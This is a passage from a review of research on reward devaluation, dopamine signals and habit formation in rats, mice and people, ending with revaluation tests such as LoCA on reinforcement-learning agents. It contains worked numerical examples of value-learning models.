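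Doll and Daw (2016), in *The expanding role of dopamine*, describe three ways this could happen. During the test, A might remind the rat of B, and B's value might then reach the dopamine neurons. B might instead have reminded the rat of A during the milk stage, so A gained a cached value then. Or the rat might have replayed both experiences between the stages, as in the replay models. The first case is the only one in which the rat works out A's value when it hears A.

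Sadacca and colleagues argue that the rats did not learn a value for A during the milk stage. A had always come before B, so B should have been a poor reminder of A, and the rats heard B many times without A. Sadacca and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, during the test abolished responding to A but not to B. If the rats had already stored a value for A, they should have responded to A even with the region silenced, as they did to B. The same reasoning would count against replay.

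This experiment raised A's value from zero, so there was no old value to replace. It shows that dopamine neurons can respond to inferred value, but it does not show that their signal drops promptly when a good outcome turns bad.

### Dopamine after a large meal

Feeding rats to satiety tests that more directly. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Their eight rats could press one lever for food pellets and another for sucrose solution. Before some sessions, the rats had an hour of free access to one of these rewards. Within the first fifth of the session, the cue for that reward triggered less dopamine release than the other cue.

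By then the rats had earned both rewards again, so the researchers also looked at the first appearance of each cue. Dopamine was lower for both cues than in the previous hungry session, with no reliable extra drop for the devalued one. A selective difference appeared only after the lever came out. While the rats pressed and waited, dopamine was lower on the first devalued trial than on the first valued trial (p = 0.012), although they had not yet received either reward in that session. The rats did not press reliably more slowly on the devalued trial, so pressing speed is unlikely to explain the difference.

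Suppose each cue is worth 0.8 to a hungry rat. If fullness halves the dopamine response to everything, both cues fall to 0.4. If the rat works out what each cue leads to, the cue for the devalued food might fall to 0.2 while the other stays at 0.8. The dopamine response looked more like the general reduction at the first cues and more like the selective one after the lever came out. A general reduction can happen immediately even if the rat doesn't know which food is coming, so an immediate change is not enough to show model-based evaluation.

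Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured rats' dopamine responses to a tone that had come before a food pellet. The rats heard two sets of tones without receiving food. Between the sets, they had half an hour with pellets, ordinary chow or no food. The dopamine response fell on the first tone after a meal of pellets, compared with no meal (p = 0.018). After chow, the drop was less clear on the first tone but present by the second. Filling up on either food therefore reduced the signal, even though the tone predicted only pellets.

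The researchers then resumed delivering pellets after the tone. The pellets triggered as much dopamine release as before the meal, and the response to the tone recovered within two pairings. In a separate test, eight rats had pressed less for pellets after the same kinds of meal. If the rats in the dopamine experiment were still full, experience had moved the dopamine signal away from the pellets' current value to them.

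The recovery was also too quick for a critic that learns slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, two pairings would close only 19 per cent of the gap between a lowered value and its old level. The meal may have left the old value intact while fullness temporarily reduced the response to it. Robke and colleagues conclude that neither a purely model-based nor a purely model-free account fits their results.

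A critic could keep separate predictions for different kinds of reward and combine them according to the body's needs. *Reward Bases* (2024) describes such a model, which in outline computes

V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

where Vᵢ(s) is the stored prediction for reward type i and mᵢ is the weight that the body's current state gives to that type. If a food cue has a stored value of 0.9 and fullness lowers the weight on food from 1 to 0.2, the cue's value falls at once to 0.18. A cue for sucrose keeps its value, provided that the model treats sucrose as a different type of reward.

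This model qualitatively reproduces the dopamine responses of rats that chose between food and sucrose after filling up on one of them. But weights that change immediately should produce a selective difference at the first cue, and Papageorgiou and colleagues did not find one until the lever came out. The model would also have trouble if illness devalued one flavour of food and the critic had only one category for all food.

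### Dopamine after a change in salt or water need

Salt provides a clearer test, because an animal short of sodium for the first time has never experienced salt as a remedy. In *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of rats that received very salty water. Sodium depletion changed the response to the salt itself, even in rats that had never tasted it while depleted, but did not change the response to a cue for salt. Cue responses developed only after the rats had extensive experience of salt while depleted. After that, they were present only when the rats needed sodium.

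A critic whose inputs include the body's state, as in Byrnes's model, would behave this way, because it would have to learn from experience what the cue is worth when sodium is low. Similarly, when Papageorgiou and colleagues' rats were hungry again, the cue for the food they had previously filled up on immediately triggered its usual dopamine release. A critic with one cached value per cue would have kept the low value from the end of the previous session.

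Cone and colleagues' result contrasts with two others. Robinson and Berridge's salt-depleted rats approached a salt cue at once, and the ventral pallidum activity that Tindell and colleagues recorded changed before the rats tasted salt again. The experiments differed, so the comparison is not exact, but together they suggest that behaviour and one value-related signal can adjust while another, the dopamine response to the cue, still reflects old experience. Someone who recorded only dopamine might conclude that the animal's wants had not changed.

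Several recent experiments confirm that dopamine follows need, but they do not test a need that is new to the animal. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025), mice learned one tone for food and another for water. The average dopamine response to the food tone, in standardised units, was 7.58 in hungry mice and 4.41 in thirsty ones. For the water tone, it was 4.62 in hungry mice and 8.40 in thirsty ones. The experimenters also activated hunger-promoting neurons in mice that had eaten freely. Dopamine neurons then responded more to the food tone but not to the water tone, which shows that a hunger signal can cause the selective change. But the mice had trained while short of both food and water, so they already knew what each reward was like when they needed it.

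Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues found that dopamine responses to drinking water or salt can switch between excitation and inhibition as a mouse's water and sodium balance changes. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) found that as rats satisfied a need for salt, their dopamine responses to it dropped sharply just before their behaviour towards it changed. This timing is consistent with dopamine helping to update behaviour, but a common cause could also drive both changes and affect the dopamine neurons first.

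### Dopamine and the devaluation of an absent food

Researchers can test whether revaluation depends on dopamine cells by silencing them at the right moment. In *Devaluing memories of reward*, Fry, Russell and colleagues (2025) first taught mice that a sound came before sucrose. They then played the sound without sucrose and made the mice ill. The mice later drank less sucrose, and their licking pattern suggested that they liked it less. The sound had apparently reminded the mice of sucrose vividly enough for them to learn an aversion to the sucrose itself.

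Silencing dopamine cells while pairing the sound with illness prevented this loss of value. Stimulating the cells during the sound made the sucrose even less palatable. These results are hard to explain if dopamine only trains a single number for each cue, because the mice changed their evaluation of a food that was not there.

The effect appeared after 16 pairings of the sound with sucrose. After 64, it appeared only if the researchers stimulated the dopamine cells. This fits Dayan and Berridge's suggestion that long training makes a cue's prediction of food less specific, but the mice might instead have stopped recalling the sucrose when they heard the sound.

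Dopamine neurons can also respond when an animal receives a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are equal in value, according to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (2024). A burst therefore does not always mean that the outcome was better than expected.

### A dopamine signal for repetition

Some dopamine activity may carry no information about reward. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which dopamine neurons in the goal-directed system signal the difference between actual and expected reward, while those in the habit system signal the difference between the action the animal chooses and the action it habitually performs.

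Greenstreet and colleagues looked for the habit signal in mice that learned to choose a side according to a sound. They found that movement-related dopamine activity in the tail (rearmost part) of the striatum matched an action prediction error, the c(a) − H(s, a) of the value-free habit model. If the mouse goes left when its habit strength for going left is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and once the habit strength has reached 0.95, the error is 0.05.

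Greenstreet and colleagues manipulated the signal and found that it strengthens associations between sounds and actions that the mouse repeats. Their modelling and experiments also indicated that a mouse could not learn from this signal which action earns a reward. The mouse has to learn that first from ordinary reward prediction errors, and the action signal then helps stabilize the association.

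This is good evidence that the brain has the kind of teaching signal that value-free habits require. It is weaker evidence about devaluation, because learning to choose a side differs from continuing to choose it when the reward is worthless. The tail of the striatum is also a different region from the one Yin and colleagues damaged, so the signal may not explain why their intact rats kept pressing. The signal complicates the interpretation of dopamine measurements, since a large burst in this region could occur just because the animal made an unpractised movement.

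### Whether the brain stores values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, question whether the brain normally uses values to choose. They define value as the worth of a particular item on a single scale that applies to every kind of good, whatever the alternatives are. They argue that most choices don't require such a value and that the usual evidence for one is weak, though they accept that the brain can probably compute one when it needs to.

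Their example of a choice without values is a bee swarm looking for a new home. Potential sites differ in about twenty ways, but a scout makes only a rough check of three or four. It then signals how good the site seems, and scouts for different sites compete to recruit more bees. The strength of a scout's signal correlates with the site's quality, even though no bee has worked out the site's overall value.

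Recordings from neurons can mislead in a similar way. A reward that an animal values highly also attracts its attention, arouses it and makes it act more vigorously, so the activity of a neuron that responds to any of these will correlate with value. In an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999), neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv think that such neurons may signal a preference the brain has already formed, rather than an input to the comparison. Other researchers found responses that stayed more stable when the alternatives changed.

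An agent can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor trained by a critic might end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would choose one of the best actions every time, but its strengths for the first and fourth actions would be equal even though the fourth earns more juice. The critic's value wouldn't distinguish the four actions either, because it is a value for the situation as a whole.

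Hayden and Niv cite an experiment with people that fits this account. The participants learned which of two options was more rewarding and, separately, which of two others was less punishing. When they later chose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to choose the less punishing one. They seem to have learned which option in each pair was better, without learning values they could compare across pairs.

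The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments that change neural activity. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that were choosing between drinks. Weak stimulation biased choices as expected if it raised the value of individual offers, and stronger stimulation made choices more variable. Stimulating a signal that merely accompanied the choice should not have had these effects, but the stimulation could still have influenced attention or preference without changing a value on a universal scale.

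Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons encode value on a common scale. Such neurons should respond to a new combination of two 0.1-millilitre offers of juice as they do to a single 0.2-millilitre offer. Their response should also stay the same when something other than the juice's worth, such as repeated exposure, changes an animal's preference. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested whether values add up in this way.

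Their argument shows the limits of correlations more convincingly than it shows that the brain lacks values. It is also compatible with a learned critic, because they dispute the value of a single item, not the critic's V(s). Mamaligas and colleagues found that most of the dopamine neurons they recorded in hungry or thirsty mice responded to both the food tone and the water tone. This would be expected if the neurons signalled value on a common scale, but also if they signalled how strongly each tone roused the mouse to act.

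### Reading a value from one animal

Recording can reveal a change before the animal acts on it, or show that a signal stayed the same when behaviour changed. Silencing can show whether the behaviour needs that signal, and at which stage. For example, the orbitofrontal experiment with sounds A and B distinguished a response that depended on the region during the test from one that did not. Neither method establishes what a signal represents unless the experimenter varies worth separately from movement, attention and the identity of the reward.

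A signal that tracks a reward's value on average may still not reflect an individual animal's preferences. Papageorgiou and colleagues found that satiety reliably changed both the rats' choices and their dopamine responses. But the size of a rat's dopamine response to the cues in a given session was not consistently related to how strongly that rat preferred one reward to the other.

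## Devaluation experiments with people

Psychologists have argued for years about devaluation tests with people, mainly because long training, which made Adams's rats insensitive to devaluation, has had little effect on people. Human tests should otherwise be easier to interpret than tests with rats, because people can say how much they want a reward, and an experimenter can devalue it by telling them something instead of giving an injection.

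### One day of practice or three

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009), Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the first human experiment in which longer training appeared to produce habits. They trained 32 hungry volunteers in a brain scanner. One abstract picture signalled that pressing a particular button could earn M&Ms, and another that pressing a different button could earn corn chips. Rewards became available on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds. One group trained for 16 minutes on one day and the other for 96 minutes over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the scanner for a three-minute extinction test.

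The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on than for the other snack, while the three-day group pressed about equally for both snacks. The effect of devaluation differed significantly between the groups (training-by-devaluation interaction, p < 0.05), although the analysis included only 16 people in one group and 15 in the other.

Activity in the posterior putamen increased over the three days. This region is part of the human counterpart of the outer striatum, which Yin and colleagues damaged in rats. But Tricomi and colleagues did not analyse scans from the extinction test, so the scans cannot show that this region caused the presses for unwanted food.

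*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce habits through longer training. The last two copied the snack experiment as closely as possible, but outside a scanner.

| Task | People | Training compared | Devaluation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting one electrode | p = 0.19 |
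| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece | p = 0.062 |
| Pressing keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Saying that some coins now cost points | p = 0.21 |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Eating one snack freely | p > 0.3 |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Eating one snack freely | p > 0.3 |

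The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but the people with the most training were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least. In both snack experiments, the data were nearly four times as likely under a model with no interaction as under a model with one. This is moderate evidence that the extra training made no difference, which is more informative than a nonsignificant result alone.

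In Amsterdam, the three-day group pressed 11,407 times on average and the one-day group 2,105 times. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to (p = 0.004), yet they were just as sensitive to devaluation. Feeling that an action has become automatic may therefore be a poor guide to whether it still depends on the outcome.

The instructions might explain why these results differ from the original. De Wit and colleagues reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. Tricomi and colleagues gave this instruction only on the first day, so their one-day group had heard it just before the test and their three-day group had heard it two days earlier. The three-day group's apparent habit may have come partly from forgetting the instruction. De Wit and colleagues thought such details were probably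 minor, and suggested that the noise and stress of a scanner might have encouraged habits.

### Did habits form within a day?

*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) repeated the snack experiment with more than 300 people in four laboratories. All three researchers from the 2009 study took part. Devaluation reduced pressing at every site, but the size of the reduction did not depend significantly on the amount of training at any of them. When Pool and colleagues combined their results with those of the earlier experiments, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference was in the expected direction but could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.23).

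Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, ran the procedure in the scanner again, with 123 people. They expected the scanner's noise, stress and unfamiliar surroundings to help produce habits, but longer training again had no effect. The absence of a scanner is therefore unlikely to explain de Wit and colleagues' results.

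Both teams then looked at individuals. For each person, Pool and colleagues calculated a behavioural adaptation index,

BAI = (V_after − V_before) − (D_after − D_before)

where V is the number of presses per second for the snack that was still valued and D is the number for the devalued snack. Suppose someone pressed three times a second for each snack before devaluation and afterwards pressed three times for one and once for the other. The index is 0 − (−2) = 2, which suggests goal-directed control. An index near zero means that devaluation made little selective difference.

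The index suggested two groups of people. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, summarises the result as about a third of the participants adjusting to devaluation and about two thirds responding almost equally for both snacks. An average can hide this split. If ten people each cut their pressing by three presses a second and twenty do not change, the average reduction is one press a second, and the whole sample looks goal-directed.

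Gera and colleagues found a similar split. Both teams argued that the procedure produces habits so readily that many people have them after a single day, so further training can have little effect. In an exploratory analysis, Pool and colleagues also found that people with high affective stress (lasting worry and negative mood) seemed habitual after moderate training, while less stressed people became habitual only with more training.

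### Replacing food with money

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) proposed the simpler explanation that many of the apparently habitual people still wanted the snack. They first objected on theoretical grounds that a habit should be stronger after three days than after one, even if it starts to form on the first day.

That objection depends on how quickly habits grow. People in de Wit and colleagues' one-day group in New York made 1,897 presses on average, divided between two buttons. Under the value-free habit rule from Miller and colleagues' model, with a learning rate of 0.01, habit strength would exceed 0.999 after 950 presses. A habit could therefore have been close to its maximum after one day, so theory alone can't establish whether the objection is right.

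Vázquez-Millán and colleagues ran a better test. They kept the pictures, keys and interval schedule but replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars, which both added to the participants' pay. One group trained for two blocks on one day and the other for twelve blocks over three days. The experimenters then announced a crisis in which earning one of the two outcomes, such as gold, would reduce the person's money. Everyone rated how pleasant each outcome now seemed, then took a self-paced extinction test.

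Unlike feeding people until they are full, devaluing an outcome with a loss of money should make that outcome something to avoid, and it leaves the other outcome as attractive as before. Of the 123 students who completed the experiment, 16 had not learned which picture went with which outcome, so the main analysis included the other 107.

Devaluation sharply reduced pressing in both training groups, and its interaction with training was not significant (p = 0.166). The evidence that training made no difference to this effect is weak, however, because the data supported a model without the interaction only 1.62 times as strongly as one with it.

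A cluster analysis again divided people into two groups, although Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted one. 71 people were clearly sensitive to devaluation and 36 were less so. Most of the 36 still had an index above zero, and the group's average was similar to that of the sensitive groups in the two earlier studies, so "less sensitive" describes them better than "habitual".

A larger share of people were in the sensitive group after longer training. The group included 31 of 55 people (56 per cent) after one day and 40 of 52 (77 per cent) after three days, a significant difference (p = 0.041). If the procedure produced habits, that share should have fallen with longer training, or at least not risen. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people with more practice understood the task better and found the announcement less confusing.

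They also found a fault in the behavioural adaptation index. Someone who presses only 0.2 times a second for each outcome before devaluation, and then stops pressing for the devalued one entirely, has an index of 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2, which is close to zero even though they could not have reduced their pressing for that outcome any further. For this reason, some participants who never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test were in the "outcome-insensitive" group.

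### People who still want the outcome

The ratings provide the evidence for failed devaluation. People in the less sensitive group rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other group did, but the two groups rated the valued outcome about the same. Across all participants, people with a bigger gap between the two ratings tended to change their behaviour more (ρ = 0.32, p < 0.001). The coefficient ρ ranges from −1 to 1 and compares people's ranks on the rating gap with their ranks on behaviour change.

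Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. Participants had rated the snacks before and after eating, so the reanalysis could measure how much more appeal the devalued snack had lost than the other one. For example, if the devalued snack fell from 4 to 1 on the pleasantness scale and the other fell from 4 to 3.5, the selective loss would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. People with a larger selective loss tended to change their pressing more, both in Pool and colleagues' data (ρ = 0.20) and in Gera and colleagues' data (ρ = 0.28).

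Devaluation seems to have been weak for different reasons in the studies. In Gera and colleagues' data, the apparently habitual people still liked the devalued snack more than other participants did. In Pool and colleagues' data, the apparently habitual people also seemed to lose some of their liking for the snack they had not eaten, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If both snacks become less attractive, a person has less reason to favour one of them, so similar pressing for both does not indicate a habit.

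Changes in hunger did not predict changes in pressing in either dataset. A person can feel full and still find a particular snack appealing, so asking only about hunger is not an adequate manipulation check. Group averages are not adequate either. Tricomi et al., de Wit et al. and Pool et al. all showed that the devalued snack's average appeal had fallen, but an average can fall a long way while some people's ratings barely change.

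Someone who is full and dislikes the thought of another crisp may still have good reason to earn one. Participants in these experiments knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test. Suppose a packet of crisps is worth nothing to someone now but will be worth 0.8 that evening. If they expect to take the crisps home, they should decide whether to press using a value somewhat below 0.8, not zero. Their pressing would look like the result of a stale value, even though the value was up to date.

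Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite several findings that fit this explanation. Hogarth and Chase found that smokers kept responding to cues for tobacco after smoking as much as they wanted, probably because they knew they would want cigarettes again later. Eder and Dignath found that devaluation had less effect when people could take the outcome home instead of receiving it straight after the task. Schwabe and Wolf reported that stress made people insensitive to devaluation by satiety. But when Buabang and colleagues used taste aversion instead, both stressed and unstressed participants rejected the food.

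The correlations are too small to explain all the apparent habits. Squaring them shows roughly how much of the variation in people's ranks the two measures share, which is about 10 per cent in the money experiment, 8 per cent in Gera and colleagues' data and 4 per cent in Pool and colleagues' data. The true relationship may be stronger, because a single rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone wants something. But some people may also have misunderstood the task, pressed out of boredom or formed real habits.

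The money experiment also changed the reward and the method of devaluation, and had no comparison group that ate to satiety. An explicit announcement might encourage people to think about consequences. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that some of the best demonstrations of habit in people also used explicit instructions. They also found no link between affective stress and sensitivity to devaluation (p = 0.40), so Pool and colleagues' exploratory finding remains uncertain.

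### Practice outside the laboratory

All these experiments may have used too little training. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new everyday habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* adds that laboratories differ from the places where people form habits, and that experimenters usually fit the practice into a few sessions instead of spreading it over weeks.

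In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, people who had five times as many training trials in one session did not form stronger avoidance habits, and neither did people whom the experimenters distracted during training.

Molinero and colleagues tested for habits with contingency degradation instead of devaluation and found no sign of them after three days of training. They doubt that more training would have changed this, because response rates had levelled off after three blocks and earlier research had found little extra habit expression after several weeks. They conclude that degradation is no better than devaluation at detecting habits in people, at least with the settings they used.

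De Wit and colleagues also describe an experiment that used habits people already had. Strong popcorn habits predicted how much stale popcorn people ate in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. This looks like a habit that depends on its surroundings, as in Bouton's work with rats. An out-of-date cached value seems a less natural explanation, since each unpleasant mouthful should have lowered it, although a slow learner might finish the popcorn before the value had fallen far.

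### Habits that appear when people must answer quickly

People may form habits in laboratory tasks and then suppress them. A self-paced test gives them plenty of time to notice that they are about to press for something they do not want.

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) varied how much time people had to prepare a response. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe the experiment, people learned which of four responses went with each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then switched the correct responses for two of the stimuli. People with more practice gave the old response more often, but only when they had to respond soon after seeing the stimulus.

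The practised response seems to be ready before the correct one, and people forced to answer in between give the practised one. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern in people switching between two sets of learned behaviours. Those with more training were more biased towards the better-practised behaviours when they answered after about 0.5 to 1 second, but the bias had largely gone at 2.5 to 3 seconds. A general loss of motivation or control would probably have affected the slower answers too.

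De Wit and colleagues had also used time pressure without finding an effect of training. In their coin experiment, each picture appeared for one second, and people had to press only if its coin was still worth points. After the Amsterdam snack test, people also took a faster test that showed each picture for 0.8 seconds. They averaged about 22 presses for the snack they wanted and fewer than three for the other.

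Time pressure may reveal habits only when people have to replace one response with another. In de Wit and colleagues' tests, people only had to withhold a response. Du and Haith (2025), whose work Vázquez-Millán and colleagues discuss, found that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more easily than starting one. If they are right, asking someone not to press is a poor way to detect a habitual response, even with a short deadline.

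Hardwick and colleagues changed which response was correct but not how much a correct response was worth, so their procedure is also not a devaluation test. The errors show that people learn something through practice that they need time to override. Like a rat's continued pressing, however, the errors do not show that what was learned is a stored value.

Luque and colleagues came closer to testing devaluation. Their participants, according to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, were slower to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value than when it had kept it. The delay grew with training and appeared only under time pressure. A person can therefore choose correctly after devaluation and still be slowed by earlier learning, which a count of correct and incorrect choices would not show.

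### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

The same difficulty affects research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people repeat actions they often know are unnecessary. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* traces the idea that OCD is a disorder of habit to a proposal by Graybiel and Rauch in 2000. They based the proposal on similarities between the brain regions involved in OCD and those thought to control habits.

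De Wit and colleagues describe experiments in which Gillan and colleagues tested the idea with avoidance. Patients and healthy volunteers learned to prevent electric shocks, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes so that its shock could no longer happen. After three training trials per stimulus, patients did as well as the healthy volunteers. After another 30 trials per stimulus, patients responded more often than the healthy volunteers to avoid the disconnected shock. At first sight, patients seemed to form habits faster.

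Later results suggest a different explanation. In a version of the coin task, patients' errors after devaluation were related to how well they knew which outcome each response produced, but not to how well they knew which response went with each stimulus. A brain-imaging study by Gillan and colleagues linked avoidance after devaluation to unusually high activity in the caudate, a region associated with goal-directed control, and found no difference in the putamen between patients and other volunteers. Both groups may therefore form equally strong habits during the extra training, with only the patients showing them because they find them harder to override.

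This matters beyond OCD because a devaluation test measures the balance between two influences. Suppose someone's tendency to repeat an action has a strength of 3 and their tendency to stop after devaluation has a strength of 5, so they stop. They would continue if the first strength rose to 6 or the second fell to 2. They would fail the test in both cases, but the habit would be stronger only in the first.

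### The two-step task

Many researchers instead use the two-step task, which involves no devaluation. In its usual form, a person first chooses between two options, left and right. Left usually leads to situation A and occasionally to situation B, and right does the reverse. In each situation, the person makes a second choice that may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

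The useful trials are those with an unlikely transition. Suppose left leads to A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3. A person chooses left, happens to arrive in B and wins. A learner that only strengthens rewarded choices will now favour left. A learner with a model of the task will raise its estimate of B instead, and will favour right because right leads to B more often. If A is worth 0.4 and the win raises B from 0.4 to 0.6, the model-based values are

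Q(left) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

Q(right) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

After a win that followed a likely transition, both learners would repeat the choice. Researchers can estimate how much each kind of learning contributes from what a person does after wins and losses of each type. They often combine the two as

Q = ωQ_MB + (1 − ω)Q_MF

where Q_MB is the model-based value, Q_MF is the cached or "model-free" value, and ω is the weight on the model-based one. An ω of 0.8 means that the person's choices mostly follow the model. Watson and colleagues count this as an advantage over a simple division into goal-directed and habitual people, because ω can take any value from 0 to 1.

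The task is less useful as a substitute for devaluation. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which model-based scores predicted how well people adjusted to devaluation, while model-free scores were unrelated to it. In a third study, model-based scores correlated moderately and positively with performance on a slips-of-action task like the coin task, and model-free scores were again unrelated. If cached values caused failures to adjust, people with higher model-free scores should have adjusted less. The evidence therefore supports using model-based scores as an approximate measure of goal-directed control, but not using model-free scores as a measure of habit.

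The task's design helps to explain this. Rewards keep arriving, so a learner with only cached values gets new information on every trial, and no outcome becomes worthless after long and stable training. The task measures which choice gets credit for a recent win, not whether an old value has gone out of date. Mistaken models are another problem. Watson and colleagues also cite Miller and colleagues' view that neither score captures habits.

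### Changing the reward or changing the path

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared two kinds of change that the successor representation handles differently. People first learned two paths through a series of situations, with a different amount of money at the end of each. They then learned about a change by starting from the middle of the paths, without returning to the beginning. In one condition, the rewards at the two ends swapped places. In the other, the rewards stayed in place, but the middle of each path now led to the other path's end. Finally, the researchers tested which starting point people preferred.

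Suppose the first path ends in 10 dollars and the second in 1 dollar. Either change makes the second starting point the better choice. In both conditions, a learner with only cached values would still prefer the first starting point, while one with a full and accurate model would switch to the second. A learner with a successor representation would switch only when the rewards changed, for the same reason that it adjusts to worthless pellets but not to a jammed flap.

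| Learner | Value of each start after the rewards change | Value of each start after the links change |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Full model | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

(The table ignores discounting.) People adjusted more when the rewards changed than when the links changed. Neither cached values nor a full and accurate model predicts this difference. But people did adjust somewhat to changed links, so a successor representation alone does not explain the results. Momennejad and colleagues favour an explanation in which people combine a successor representation with some model-based evaluation.

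Alternatively, people may have found the new links harder to learn or remember than the new rewards, in which case even a learner that relied entirely on planning would do worse with the new links. But if people do store predictions of where their actions lead, an ordinary devaluation test will miss one way those predictions go wrong. Someone could know exactly what each outcome is worth today and still overvalue an action because it used to lead to a better outcome.

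## Revaluation tests on artificial learning agents

Experiments on artificial agents avoid several difficulties of testing rats and people. The experimenter writes the agent's reward function, and so knows what each outcome is worth and whether it has lost its value. The critic is software that returns a number for any situation, and the experimenter can read that number before and after a change without letting the agent act. Researchers can also copy a trained agent exactly, devalue an outcome for one copy and leave the other alone.

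Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that two identical copies of an agent may behave differently because they choose partly at random, so experimenters have to compare repeated runs. If the experiment measures further learning, the copies must also start with the same stored experience, because an agent that replays its past keeps learning from it.

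### Changing a reward in one place

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, based on experiments with animals and people. The agent's environment has two end points, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2, so from most places the agent should learn to head for T1. The experimenters then cut the reward at T1 to 1. For a while they start the agent only in a small zone around T1, which it can't leave without ending the episode. Finally, they start it between the two end points and see which way it goes.

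The agent still receives rewards while it is in the zone, so this is not an extinction test. But the agent cannot repeat the journey to T1 from further away, just as a rat that eats poisoned pellets away from the lever cannot press it.

Suppose a starting point is 20 steps from each end, and the discount factor is 0.97, as in van Seijen and colleagues' simplest task. Before the change, heading for T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹⁹ = 2.24 and heading for T2 is worth 1.12. Afterwards, heading for T1 is worth 0.56. If an agent with cached values has practised only near T1 since the change, it still has 2.24 stored for heading to T1 from the distant starting point, so it wrongly heads for T1 from there.

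Van Seijen and colleagues measured the delay by letting the agent train everywhere again and testing it at regular intervals:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

where fᵢ is the fraction of runs in test i that end at T2, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests come every 1,000 steps and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then always 1, the regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 steps. An agent that had already worked out the consequences near T1 would have a regret of 0.

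In a 25-by-4 grid, an agent that learned a model and recalculated every value from it had a regret of 0. Its regret was still 0 when it learned the model ten times more slowly, so the test can distinguish slow learning from stale values. Sarsa(λ), a standard method that caches action values, had a regret of about 14,900 steps.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a program that had set records on Atari games by planning with a learned model, on Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. MuZero's lowest regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), an agent with cached values, so MuZero adjusted sooner but not immediately. PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, could not learn this version of the task, so the test could not show whether its values were stale.

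### Why agents with models failed

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test by measuring the agent's average reward from starting points across its world while it was still training only near T1. Once an agent can train everywhere, even one with cached values eventually adapts to the change, so its speed of adaptation is a poor measure of planning. An agent passes the revised test if it gets close to the best possible reward both before and after the change.

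PlaNet searches its model for a good series of actions, while DreamerV2 uses its model to generate imagined experience and trains an actor and a critic on it. Each agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm, using only images, and could earn rewards at two targets. After the reward at the first target fell, both agents failed to learn to prefer the second.

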